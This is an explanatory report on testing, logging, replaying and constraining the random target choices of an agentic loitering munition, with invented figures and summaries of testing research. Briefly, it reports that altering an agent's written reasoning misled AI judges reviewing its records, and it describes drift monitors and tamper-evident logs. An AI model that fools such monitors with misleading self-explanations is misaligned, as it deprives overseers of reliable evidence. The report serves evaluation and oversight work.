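The case for a baseline is strong, partly because small effects are easy to mistake for noise. The study cites research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents reported effects smaller than their own run-to-run variation. But a baseline takes many runs. If planning times are normally distributed, estimating their standard deviation to within about 10% takes nearly 200 runs for each combination of task and starting memory. The researchers also note that an average can hide erratic behavior on a few tasks when a system is steady on most others.

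The study has limits. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from published descriptions of test methods and agentic systems, and ran no experiments. Much of the literature they used was written before agentic systems entered service. Secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and testers' informal practices rarely appear in official documents. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They excluded simple rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so their findings apply to a munition only if it plans over many steps, keeps memories or otherwise works like an agent.

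### Errors and memories that carry over

Experiments provide good evidence that variation grows within a run. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which the agents followed different strategies. An early mistake can thus make several later ones more likely. A tester who counted thousands of steps as independent trials would greatly overestimate how much information they provide.

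Counting whole trajectories avoids this error, provided the test missions are as long as the real ones. Suppose the munition completes 299 missions of 50 steps without a failure, which shows a failure rate below 1% per mission, and the commander wants to use it for missions of 200 steps. If every step carries the same independent risk, the bound for the longer mission is about 3.9%. If small navigation errors accumulate so that the risk at each step rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the bound is about 15%. The 50-step test results cannot be used to determine which bound is right.

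Testing the stages of a task separately takes fewer runs, but the results can mislead if one cause produces errors in more than one stage. For example, the munition might attack the truck only if its classifier mistakes the truck for armour and a separate check misses the mistake. If each error has a 1% chance and the two are independent, both happen once in 10,000 cases. If mud on the truck causes both errors, they happen together once in 100 cases. Separate tests would show the same error rates either way.

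*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, and shows that the number of attempts in real use that the results can cover depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one example, the task has four stages, and the agent has failed all ten test attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps each stage it has completed, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each stage never rises above its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures could break this assumption.

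Memory can also make separate runs depend on each other. Suppose a munition chooses between vehicles A and B with equal probability on its first run, stores the result and repeats that choice from then on. A tester who runs it ten times will see ten attacks on A or ten on B. Ten independent choices with equal odds would all match only 0.2% of the time, so a tester who assumes the runs are independent would probably conclude that the munition follows a fixed rule. But only the first run involved a random choice, and another munition of the same type might always attack the other vehicle.

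Clearing the memory before every run restores independence, but the test then represents the weapon only as it is on its first day of use. A better approach is to treat the memory as part of the situation. The tester can prepare several realistic memories, start repeated runs from identical copies of each, and apply the design effect to runs that share a memory. If the weapon keeps learning after the test, the results apply only while its memory resembles those the tester prepared. Richard and colleagues point out that nothing in current practice would prompt anyone to retest the weapon, because its software version has not changed.

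## Choosing which situations to test

A tester who knows how many runs the budget allows still has to choose which situations to test. The munition might meet A, B and C in rain or at dusk, on mud or asphalt, with smoke in the air or a dozen other vehicles in view. If a tester lists 15 such conditions and gives each five possible values, there are about 30.5 billion combinations. (All the munition figures in this section are invented for illustration.) A simulator that ran one combination a second would need almost 970 years to run them all.

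### Why a random sample is not enough

Sparrow and colleagues called this growth a state-space explosion. An autonomous system's behaviour depends on its inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the courses of action open to it. They concluded that these combine in so many ways that testers could never try even a representative sample.

Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they know who the voters are and can give each an equal chance of selection. To estimate how often a weapon will fail in war, a tester would have to sample situations roughly as often as they will occur there. Sparrow and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to know those frequencies, "even in the absence of an adversary".

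Suppose the munition attacks the wrong object in 1% of scenes on dry roads and 20% of scenes on wet ones. Its overall failure rate is 2.9% if a tenth of the attacks take place on wet roads, and 10.5% if half do. A million test runs could measure both rates very precisely without showing which overall rate to expect. The objection therefore applies mainly to a single overall failure rate. Testers can still measure the rate in each kind of scene, if they have thought to separate wet roads from dry ones.

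Later American work acknowledges the problem but differs on what testers can do about it. Porter and colleagues emphasize understanding how a system decides, because testers have no grounds for inferring what a black box will do in scenarios they have not tried. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible conditions and scenarios, but says simulators can examine trillions of scenarios by running faster than real time. It also recommends designed experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Sparrow and colleagues had doubted that such experiments could guarantee adequate coverage, and the guidebook does not claim that they can.

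The Department of Defense's research and engineering office explains that testers can deal with a very large state space if they can describe how performance varies across it, because they can then interpolate between test points. But machine-learning systems often change their output abruptly when the input changes slightly. If the munition identifies the truck correctly from 500 metres and from 700, a tester cannot safely assume that it will do so from 600.

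The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers to define the operational space and justify their conclusions across all of it. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the procedures for testing them are not yet mature. This excludes much of the software most likely to choose at random. The manual calls AI models "often complex and stochastic", but it asks testers to consider randomness in training, which can produce two different models from the same data.

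### What random choice adds

Suppose the munition makes five decisions in a row, such as its route, height, camera, target and angle of attack, and picks each at random from three equally likely options. There are 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences of choices from a single starting point. With ten decisions, there would be 59,049.

If all 243 paths are equally likely, a tester who repeats the scene will need about 1,476 runs on average to see them all. The last few take longest, because when only one path is missing, each run has a one in 243 chance of showing it. Unequal odds make the wait far longer. If each decision has one option with a probability of 5.5%, the truck's probability at a temperature of 0.1, the path that takes the unlikely option all five times occurs about once in 2 million runs.

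If a weapon makes five decisions in a run, each with three options, a tester who can override the random number generator and set each choice can cover every sequence of choices in 243 runs. Covering every pair of choices, rather than every full sequence, takes only 11 well-chosen runs. The five decisions form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of options, which makes 90 combinations, and each run covers ten of them.

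| Plan | Runs | What the tester assumes about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for chance to show every path | About 1,476 on average | Any combination of choices may matter |
| Dictate every path | 243 | Any combination may matter, and a dictated choice has the same effect as a drawn one |
| Cover every three choices | 33 | No failure needs more than three particular choices |
| Cover every pair of choices | 11 | No failure needs more than two |

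Suppose the munition mistakes the truck for armour only when it takes the eastern route, flies low and uses its infrared camera. The plan with 11 runs can include at most 110 of the 270 possible sets of three choices, so it may well miss this one. To rely on testing pairs of choices, the tester needs a reason to rule out such failures, such as code showing that the route cannot affect the classifier. This is hard to show for a moving weapon, because each choice changes what its cameras record next.

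Some paths may also be impossible. If the eastern route hides B behind a hill, the tester has to remove the combinations that include both the eastern route and B, then work out a new set of runs. None of the plans covers a second starting point, and finding out whether a path always ends the same way takes repeated runs.

### Grouping similar inputs and testing the edges

An older way to reduce the number of tests is equivalence partitioning, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one example from each. If "two military vehicles, one civilian truck, dry road" is a class, one scene represents thousands. The method can find faults that affect a whole class with few tests, but it cannot reveal that the tester drew the classes wrongly.

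Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that proposes two changes, each reassigning one unit. One change moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both in the class "reassign one unit" might examine only the harmless one. Similarly, a tester who defined classes by the vehicles in view would treat the empty salt flat and the street with the clinic as interchangeable.

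Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of classes, so testers add cases at each edge and on either side of it. If the munition must exclude objects within 100 metres of a clinic, they place B at 99, 100 and 101 metres. If the munition treats gaps of less than 0.02 as ties, they test gaps of 0.019, 0.020 and 0.021. The guidebook describes tools that search a simulation for places where the output changes rapidly. Testers can then examine those places in live trials.

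A softmax rule has no sharp cutoff, but small scoring errors change its probabilities most near a tie, so testing there is the quickest way to find out whether camera noise or a change of light affects the choice. The near ties that matter most are between the truck and B, since switching between A and B does no harm when both are acceptable targets. A tester should look for conditions, such as a tarpaulin over the truck's load, that bring the truck's score close to B's. These tests will still miss confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a certain type of bus a score of 0.95, there may be no near tie to prompt a test of it.

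### Combining conditions

Combinatorial testing applies the idea of covering pairs to weather, terrain and any other condition a tester can list. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a test set, so when *t* = 2, it is the proportion of valid pairs that appear.

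The tester lists the conditions, reduces continuous ones, such as temperature, to a few values, and strikes out combinations that cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30°C. Software then searches for a small set of runs that includes every remaining pair of values. Thirteen conditions with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 runs can cover every pair.

The method counts combinations and does not use probabilities, so the tester does not need to know how often it will rain in the war. This avoids the objection that Sparrow and colleagues raised, but it gives the tester only a list of combinations in which the munition failed, with no failure rate that a commander could apply to the next attack. The tests can also miss faults that occur between the chosen values. If the tester divides light into day, dusk and night, a fault that occurs only when the sun is at one particular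 angle may never appear.

When events happen in succession, their order can matter as well as their combination. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits Kuhn and Higdon with extending the method to sequences of *t* events. Five events during a flight, including the loss of the radio link and the first sight of the truck, can happen in 120 orders. Testing them in any one order and then in reverse covers both orders of every pair. This is a quick way to check for faults that depend on one event coming before another, but it is poor at finding faults that need three events in a particular order.

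### Searching for failures

A tester can use earlier results to direct later tests towards the weapon's weak points, instead of spreading tests evenly. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes as a reinforcement-learning problem. An adversary program chooses disturbances, such as glare, a gust or a late radar return, and a simulator calculates how the system responds and whether it fails. The adversary gets more reward for failures caused by likely disturbances, so over many runs it learns the most probable ways to make the system fail. Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely ways a mid-air collision could happen.

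With the munition, the tester can also let the adversary choose the random draw, with a penalty that is larger for less likely draws. Suppose the munition attacks the truck when the draw selects it in clear air, which has a probability of 5.5%, and whenever a rare kind of haze appears, which has a probability of 1%. The search should report the draw as the more likely cause. But the tester supplied the 1% figure, so the ranking is wrong if that haze is common where the troops are going.

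*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. The method found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, needed more computation but found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur.

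A search can look more thorough than it is. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), adaptive strategies with a budget of 50 tests achieved 66% to 86% of what was possible with perfect foresight. The paper cautions that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied, severe or representative ones. For example, an adversarial search that finds one failure caused by glare may return many versions of it. The share of searched runs that fail is therefore not the weapon's failure rate, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that the weapon is safe.

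Every method so far also works only if the tester can recognise a failure. When the right choice is unclear, testers can use metamorphic testing, one of the methods *Gimitest* (2026) describes for testing reinforcement-learning policies. They compare runs whose results should be related. For example, mirroring the scene from left to right should not change the munition's probability of attacking A. A change from 62% to 40% would reveal a fault, and testers would not need to decide which vehicle the munition should attack.

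### Turning a biased sample into a failure rate

Importance sampling lets testers over-represent dangerous scenes and still estimate how often the weapon will fail in ordinary use. They give each run a weight that corrects for the bias:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *p*(*s*ᵢ) / *q*(*s*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of runs, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability of scene *s*ᵢ in use, *p*, divided by its probability in the test, *q*.

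Suppose 2% of scenes in use contain a muddy truck, and the munition attacks muddy trucks 10% of the time and clean ones never. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect only two failures and would have a 14% chance of seeing none. If half the test scenes contain a muddy truck, the tester should see about 50 failures. Each run with a muddy truck has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, so the estimated failure rate is still 50 × 0.04/1,000, or 0.2%. The standard error falls from 0.14 percentage points to about 0.03. Ordinary testing would need about 26,000 runs to match that precision.

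The weights can also make an estimate depend heavily on a single test. Each scene with a clean truck has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96, so one unexpected attack on a clean truck would nearly double the estimate, to 0.4%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) both limit the weights by drawing some of the tests from ordinary conditions. If a fifth of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed five.

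The formula also needs *p*, the frequency of each scene in use, which Sparrow and colleagues say nobody knows. Testers can reweight the same runs to show how much *p* affects the estimated failure rate. If muddy trucks appear in 10% of scenes, the 50 failures imply a failure rate of 1%, and if they appear in 30%, the rate is 3%. A commander who knows the area may be able to say which frequency is closer to the truth.

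The random draw is easier to handle than the weather because the software contains its probabilities. Suppose that for each of the five decisions, the munition picks one of three options with probabilities of 49.6%, 44.9% and 5.5%, and that it fails only if it picks the least likely option every time. A tester who forces the software through all 243 possible sequences will find the one that fails, and can multiply the five probabilities to calculate that it would occur about once in 2 million runs.

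*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) likewise multiplies the weights of successive steps. Its learned policy for a robot called Go2 failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

### Simulators and live trials

Only a simulator can supply that many runs, and its results are useful only if it resembles the real world closely enough. The guidebook recommends alternating between simulated and real tests. Testers explore widely in simulation, then repeat a few of the same tests in real conditions and check that both sets of results have a similar average and spread. Where possible, the simulator should run the weapon's actual software. If that software was built to run only in real time, speeding up the simulation can make it less realistic.

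A small error in a simulator can greatly distort the measured shares of choices. At a temperature of 0.02, the softmax draw selects A 62% of the time and B 38%. If the simulator makes B's outline slightly too clear and adds 0.01 to its score, the measured shares become 50% each. The distortion is worse if real trucks score 0.70 but simulated trucks look too clean and score 0.60. The tester would then measure one attack on the truck in about 96,000 runs, when the real rate is about one in 650.

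Live trials are a poor way to catch such errors if testers look only at which vehicle the munition attacks. They would need about 130 flights to distinguish a 62% share from an even one, and almost 2,000 to be reasonably sure of seeing a choice that occurs once in 650. Comparing the scores takes far fewer flights. If camera noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.01, one flight is enough to reveal an error of 0.1, and about eight will usually reveal an error of 0.01. This is a strong practical reason to give testers access to the scores.

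No public defence test report from 2025 or 2026 appears to give figures from these methods for a learned weapon policy. The closest published work is aviation research, done mostly in simulation. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learned flight controllers over 1,000 episodes per set. The tests included control surfaces jammed at nine positions, some of them between those used in training, and a fluttering fault that was absent from training. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes agents that developed tactics fighter pilots recognised, but leaves hardware tests for future work.

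Live tests involve far fewer engagements. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned controller for a drone interceptor flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. Simulated engagements had ended when the interceptor reached the target, so they could not have shown what it did next. In real flight, it flew through the virtual target and then sometimes turned violently to find it again. Earlier flights had also supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second to a controller trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

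*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 tests of a safety filter that keeps an aircraft within set limits, flown on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter, which is not a learned policy, passed all 14 test points. Even if those had been 14 independent runs of one situation, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

### Coverage needs a stated whole

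A test coverage percentage is only informative if the reader knows what was counted. The 11 runs that cover every pair of choices cover at most 41% of the sets of three and 4.5% of the paths. They might also execute every line of the selection code, which is why the guidebook warns that code coverage does not show whether the whole system was tested adequately. *AgentAssay* avoids this ambiguity in a measure for AI agents that use software tools. It lists the smallest and largest values that each tool accepts, then calculates the fraction of them that the tests have reached.

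Developers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain in advance, which lists the weather, road types and speeds for which they designed the car. Richard and colleagues suggest that military testers could also declare a set of operating conditions, sample it systematically and claim coverage only of that set. For the munition, the set could be the conditions in the sample requirement: daytime, dry or wet weather, and up to 20 civilian vehicles in view. Another tester can check this claim, although it is narrower than a claim that the weapon is safe.

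Richard and colleagues also give the main objection, that a battlefield is harder to specify than a road and contains an opponent. An enemy who learns the limits can burn tyres to make smoke, or park a 21st truck. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that military testing is never really complete because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine a system. A list of weather and terrain can also miss conditions that no enemy created. Wood recounts that six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007.

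Testers can answer part of the objection by including smoke, decoys and jamming in the declared set. Porter and colleagues suggest that testers also compare how quickly an enemy can find a new trick with how quickly their own side can counter it. For systems too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, they propose fielding the least risky function first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The munition could begin as an unarmed scout that logs when it would have attacked B. The logs would record real conditions, but an enemy may not bother to deceive a scout as it would a weapon.

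## Recording, replaying and comparing runs

Suppose the munition attacks C, the civilian truck, in one test run. The tester must find out whether the software has a defect or the draw landed on an option that the settings left open. (All the munition figures in this section are invented for illustration.)

A run's result alone may be only weak evidence of a defect. Suppose that, before the run, the tester put the chance of a hidden defect that makes the munition attack C in a tenth of runs at 1 in 1,000. At a temperature of 0.1, a munition without the defect attacks C in 5.5% of runs, so one attack raises the tester's estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. At a temperature of 0.02, it does so about once in 96,000 runs, so one attack raises the estimate to about 91%.

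Even if the attack was bad luck, the temperature setting may need correcting.

### What to record for each decision

Testers can do much better if the munition records how it reached each decision. A record of the bad run, at a temperature of 0.1, might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for this run | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera and radar data, with arrival times | What the software had to work with |
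| Classifications and scores | A 0.82 and B 0.81, military; C 0.60, civilian | Whether it recognised and scored each object correctly |
| Options excluded, with reasons | None | Whether an exclusion rule ran |
| Probabilities | A 49.6%, B 44.9%, C 5.5% | Whether they follow from the scores and settings |
| Random seed and number drawn | Seed 7731, number 0.961 | Whether the draw matched the probabilities |
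| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, temperature 0.1 | Whether this was the approved configuration |
| Retained memory | Two earlier sightings of B | Whether past events affected the choice |
| Action taken | Attacked C | Whether the munition carried out the selection |

In this design, a number below 0.496 selects A, one from 0.496 to 0.945 selects B, and anything higher selects C. The munition drew 0.961, which selects C, so the draw worked correctly.

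A log can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent those models a temperature setting. When the software could not read an agent's decision, it filled in a default answer, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A munition's log should distinguish a target that the draw selected from one that a backup rule supplied after a delay.

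*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool for studying agents that guards against a similar error. The tool records both the model name a researcher requests and the name the provider reports, because a provider may change the model behind a name. It also logs each time an agent selects, uses or alters a stored memory.

Simpler recorders often leave out the reasons for a decision. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that early driverless cars carried basic event recorders that showed investigators what went wrong but not why. *The case for an ethical black box* proposed that robots continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, as aircraft flight recorders do. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), proponents of the idea later tested several such recorders,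 including two for small robots, and drafted an open standard.

### Finding the stage that failed

With a full record, a tester can use Sparrow and colleagues' division into perceiving, reasoning and selecting to locate an error. The tester first compares the recorded classifications with what was on the range. If the software listed the truck as an armoured vehicle, perception failed, unless the saved image shows that a dirty lens or a faulty camera caused the mistake. If the software recognised a civilian truck but scored it 0.83, the error was in its reasoning.

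If the classification and score were both right, the tester checks the exclusions. If the software was required to remove civilian objects before the draw, finding C among the options reveals a defect in selection. Without such a rule in the design, the munition did what its settings allowed, and the fault is in the design.

An attack can also have more than one cause. If glare raised C's score from 0.60 to 0.72, the chance of selecting C rose from 5.5% to about 16%. The draw worked properly, but the scoring error accounted for about two-thirds of that 16% chance. A tester who checked only the draw would miss the error and attribute the attack to chance.

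Sparrow and colleagues warn that even the first comparison is difficult. A machine's internal picture of the world is a database built for the machine's use, so testers need the designers to specify what a correct entry looks like. The database may also be incomplete. If it has no way to record protected buildings, every entry can be accurate while the munition attacks B beside the clinic, and more training on vehicles will not help.

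Their main example was a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car might have misclassified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, predicted that the pedestrian would move out of the way in time, or detected the danger and left the response to the safety driver. They wrote before the official findings were published and called these explanations speculative, but each would have required a different correction.

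Some errors can be reduced only by increasing others. If the classifier had a higher threshold for labelling an object as armour, the munition would attack fewer trucks but overlook more real armour.

Tom Keeley's chapter in Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* separates a quick audit, which shows what information a system used, from a detailed one, which shows how it combined that information. If people ask why a weapon ignored children beside a building, the quick audit may be enough to show that the system used no information about them. Keeley says a review of a critical decision should take under 30 minutes with the right design method. But he heads the company that sells the method he favours, which suits written policies better than neural networks.

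Testers should also be wary of a language model's explanations of its own actions. Richard and colleagues cite research on AI judges that review agents' records, in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Scores and exclusions taken directly from the selection code are better evidence.

### Replaying the run

To confirm a diagnosis, the tester can try to make the munition repeat the run. A stored seed reproduces the run's sequence of random numbers, but the munition makes the same choices only if it uses those numbers in the same order and for the same purposes.

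For example, the software might use one random number for each object it tracks before it selects a target. If a bird appears in the second run, the software uses an extra number, and target selection gets the next one in the sequence. That might be 0.207 instead of 0.961, so the munition attacks A. Engineers can prevent this by giving target selection its own sequence, or by recording the number drawn and reusing it in the replay.

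Neither method helps if late sensor data or different rounding changes the probabilities. Khatchadourian therefore treats a seed as useful information about a run, but not as a guarantee that the run can be repeated exactly.

The remedy is to record everything that reaches the software from outside, with its order and timing: camera frames, radar returns, satellite positions, radio messages and clock readings. On a test bench, the tester feeds the recorded inputs to the same software on the same type of processor, starting from the same memory contents. Khatchadourian calls this a controlled replay, as opposed to a live rerun, in which the system gathers new information.

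A controlled replay also lets the tester change one thing at a time. If the tester adds a rule that removes C and keeps the recorded number 0.961, the munition selects B. This is a fair test because the new rule acts only after the munition has collected its data. If the tester sends the munition along another route, its camera should capture different images, which the recording does not contain. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which covers software that checks contracts, accepts a replay only when the recording includes everything the alternative decision depends on. For other changes, the tester needs a simulator or another flight.

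Richard and colleagues warn that a replay shows that the recorded configuration is reproducible, not that the whole fielded system is. If vibration loosens a camera cable and the recorder saves only processed images, the replay will reproduce the bad images but not the loose cable. Five hundred identical replays would show that the software responds consistently to that recording, but they would not measure how often cables work loose.

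### Tracing the influence of memory

Richard and colleagues also discuss tracing, in which testers log the plans, tools and memories that a system uses at each step and compare the logs of repeated runs. A trace might show that the munition read an old note, "B may be a decoy", before attacking A, but not that the note caused the choice, since the munition might have attacked A without reading it.

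To find out, the tester can keep the scene and software fixed and vary the memory. One set of runs includes the note, another leaves it out, and a control set starts with no memory. If the munition attacks A in 90% of runs with the note and 50% without it, and there are enough runs of each kind to rule out chance, the note affects the choice of target.

It also helps to know where each memory came from. Richard and colleagues describe a surveillance system that passes its observations and inferences to the next officer on watch without marking which are which. If the munition did the same, nobody could tell whether it had seen that B was an inflatable tank or guessed it. The system has to label each memory when creating it, and Richard and colleagues say developers rarely arrange for this.

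Testers also have to decide which parts of two runs to compare. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, it chose to quarantine a faulty record every time but called the tool for alerting a person only once. A munition could likewise attack target A in all three runs but check the list of protected sites in only one, and a tester who compared only the targets would miss the difference.

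These percentages depend on the number of repeats. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian ran some models three times per case and others eight, so these figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models.

### Comparing versions after an update

After an update, engineers do regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that nothing has become worse. With ordinary software, they can check that the outputs are identical, but two runs of the same version of the munition may differ. Fixing the seed does not solve this, because an update that uses one extra random number could change the target in many test runs without changing the odds of choosing each target.

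The tester therefore has to compare how often each version makes each choice. At a temperature of 0.02, the old version attacks A in 62% of runs. If an update reduces this to 50%, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.62 and *p*₂ is 0.50, so *n* is about 265 runs per version, or 530 in all. The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for a test that looks for a change in either direction. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. Detecting a fall to 56% takes about 1,050 runs per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

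*AgentAssay* uses a similar formula but tests only for a decline, which would reduce the 265 runs to about 209. Testing only for a decline makes sense for a success rate, where an increase is welcome, but a rise in A's share could be as important as a fall.

*AgentAssay* also allows a test to end as "inconclusive". Suppose the old version attacks A in 19 of 30 runs and the new one in 15 of 30. The difference is not statistically significant, but 30 runs are far too few to show that nothing changed. With 100,000 runs of each version, a test could detect a one-percentage-point shift between A and B that is too small to need correcting. *AgentAssay* therefore reports a regression only if the change is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

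Testing many scenes creates more false alarms. With 20 independent scenes and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, an unchanged munition has a 64% chance of failing at least one comparison. Dividing the 5% among the scenes keeps the overall false-alarm rate to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed to about 504 per version in each scene.

Here too, testers can avoid most of the runs by reading the probabilities just before the draw. If they feed the same recorded inputs to both versions, a single replay will show a change from 62% to 50% in that scene.

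### Measuring how far two versions differ

When there are many options, testers may want one number for the overall change. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities of option *i* in the two versions, *m*ᵢ is their average, and a term with zero probability counts as zero. The result is 0 if the versions have identical probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same option. Richard and colleagues cite MI9, a monitoring system that uses the measure to detect changes in how agents use tools.

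The divergence is about 0.011 for the change from 62% A and 38% B to an even split. If a different update leaves A at 62%, lowers B to 37% and gives C, the civilian truck, 1%, the divergence is only about 0.005, although this update is far worse. Divergence doesn't measure harm, so testers should check C's share separately.

Chance also produces some divergence. Two batches of 30 runs from the same version, with a 62% to 38% split, will diverge by about 0.012 on average, which is more than a real change from that split to an even one would produce. The tester should therefore check whether the new version diverges from the old one by more than batches of the old version diverge from each other.

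### Changes after fielding

Sparrow and colleagues wrote that regression testing of autonomous systems never ends, although occasional spot checks may be enough. They noted that Directive 3000.09, as it stood in 2018, required continued regression testing for weapons. The software, the missions and the surroundings can all change after approval.

For systems that keep memories, Richard and colleagues suggest saving a frozen copy of the approved version, including its starting memory. Testers would periodically give the copy a sample of inputs from real missions and compare its choices with those of the fielded system. This can reveal changes that were not caused by an update.

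The comparison cannot show whether the change is an improvement. A system that attacks B less often may have learned that B is a decoy, or it may have learned something false from data collected on one dusty afternoon. The comparison also cannot reveal an error that both the updated system and the frozen copy share. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, both may attack it at the same rate.

Frequent checks also need a stricter threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a team that checks an unchanged system every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

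### What a small weapon can record

Sparrow and colleagues warned that limits on space, weight and power would sometimes restrict recording equipment. Half an hour of uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes up about 336 gigabytes. Decision records without images take up only 36 megabytes over the same period, if each is two kilobytes and the munition makes ten decisions a second. Compressing the video saves space but may change the scores in a replay. A reasonable compromise is to keep every decision record, but full images only for the last ten seconds before a selection, which take up about 1.9 gigabytes.

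The munition also destroys its recorder when it explodes. Testers can fly it without a warhead and recover the recorder, but this is usually impossible in combat. The munition could transmit its last decision record before impact, and a two-kilobyte record would take less than two seconds to send even at 10 kilobits a second. However, an enemy may jam the link or use the signal to locate the munition. Even if the record arrived, the images would probably be lost, so investigators would have the scores but could not check them against the scene.

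A recovered record is useful only if people can trust it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. Engineers can add a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to the next one, so that altering an entry later breaks the chain of fingerprints. Someone must also keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or a forger could rebuild the whole chain without being detected. Khatchadourian points out that the fingerprints reveal tampering but cannot restore the original entry.

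Secrecy limits who can use the record. An enemy who recovered an unexploded munition could learn from its scores how to build a better decoy, so forces have reason to encrypt the log. Keeley does not expect humanitarian organisations to get access to detailed audits. An outside group might therefore learn that the munition attacked a truck but not whether the truck's score was wrong. The contract can require developers to give government testers the logs and the software needed to read them, so that developers cannot withhold these details as proprietary.

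## Limiting the choices open to the weapon in use

A record explains a bad attack only after it has happened. To prevent one, designers and commanders can restrict what the weapon may choose. If every option in the draw is acceptable, nobody needs to predict the draw. The hard part is keeping unacceptable options out, and since every kind of limit has gaps, designers use several together. (The munition figures in this section are again invented for illustration.)

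### Area, time and target type

The outermost limits, which UN negotiators have discussed, restrict where and for how long the weapon may attack, and what kinds of object it may target. They reduce what the weapon can encounter. If civilian trucks enter the search area at random, at an average of 12 an hour, at least one will appear in 99.8% of half-hour searches but only 63% of five-minute ones.

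These limits also cap the harm if everything else fails. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a faulty weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. A single-use munition can make one wrong attack, while a drone with eight missiles could make eight.

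A munition can enforce limits on area and time using satellite positioning and a clock, although an enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals. A limit on target type is harder to enforce because it depends on the classifier.

### Fixing the options before the draw

Within those limits, the software builds the admissible set. At a temperature of 0.1, the civilian truck C would have a 5.5% chance of being chosen. Removing it leaves A at 52.5% and B at 47.5%. The software has to remove C outright, because halving C's score to 0.30 would still leave it a chance of about one in 350.

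In reinforcement learning, a shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if the permitted risk is zero, a shield can keep every policy safe without ever interfering with a policy that is already safe. If designers tolerate some risk, no shield can guarantee both in every case.

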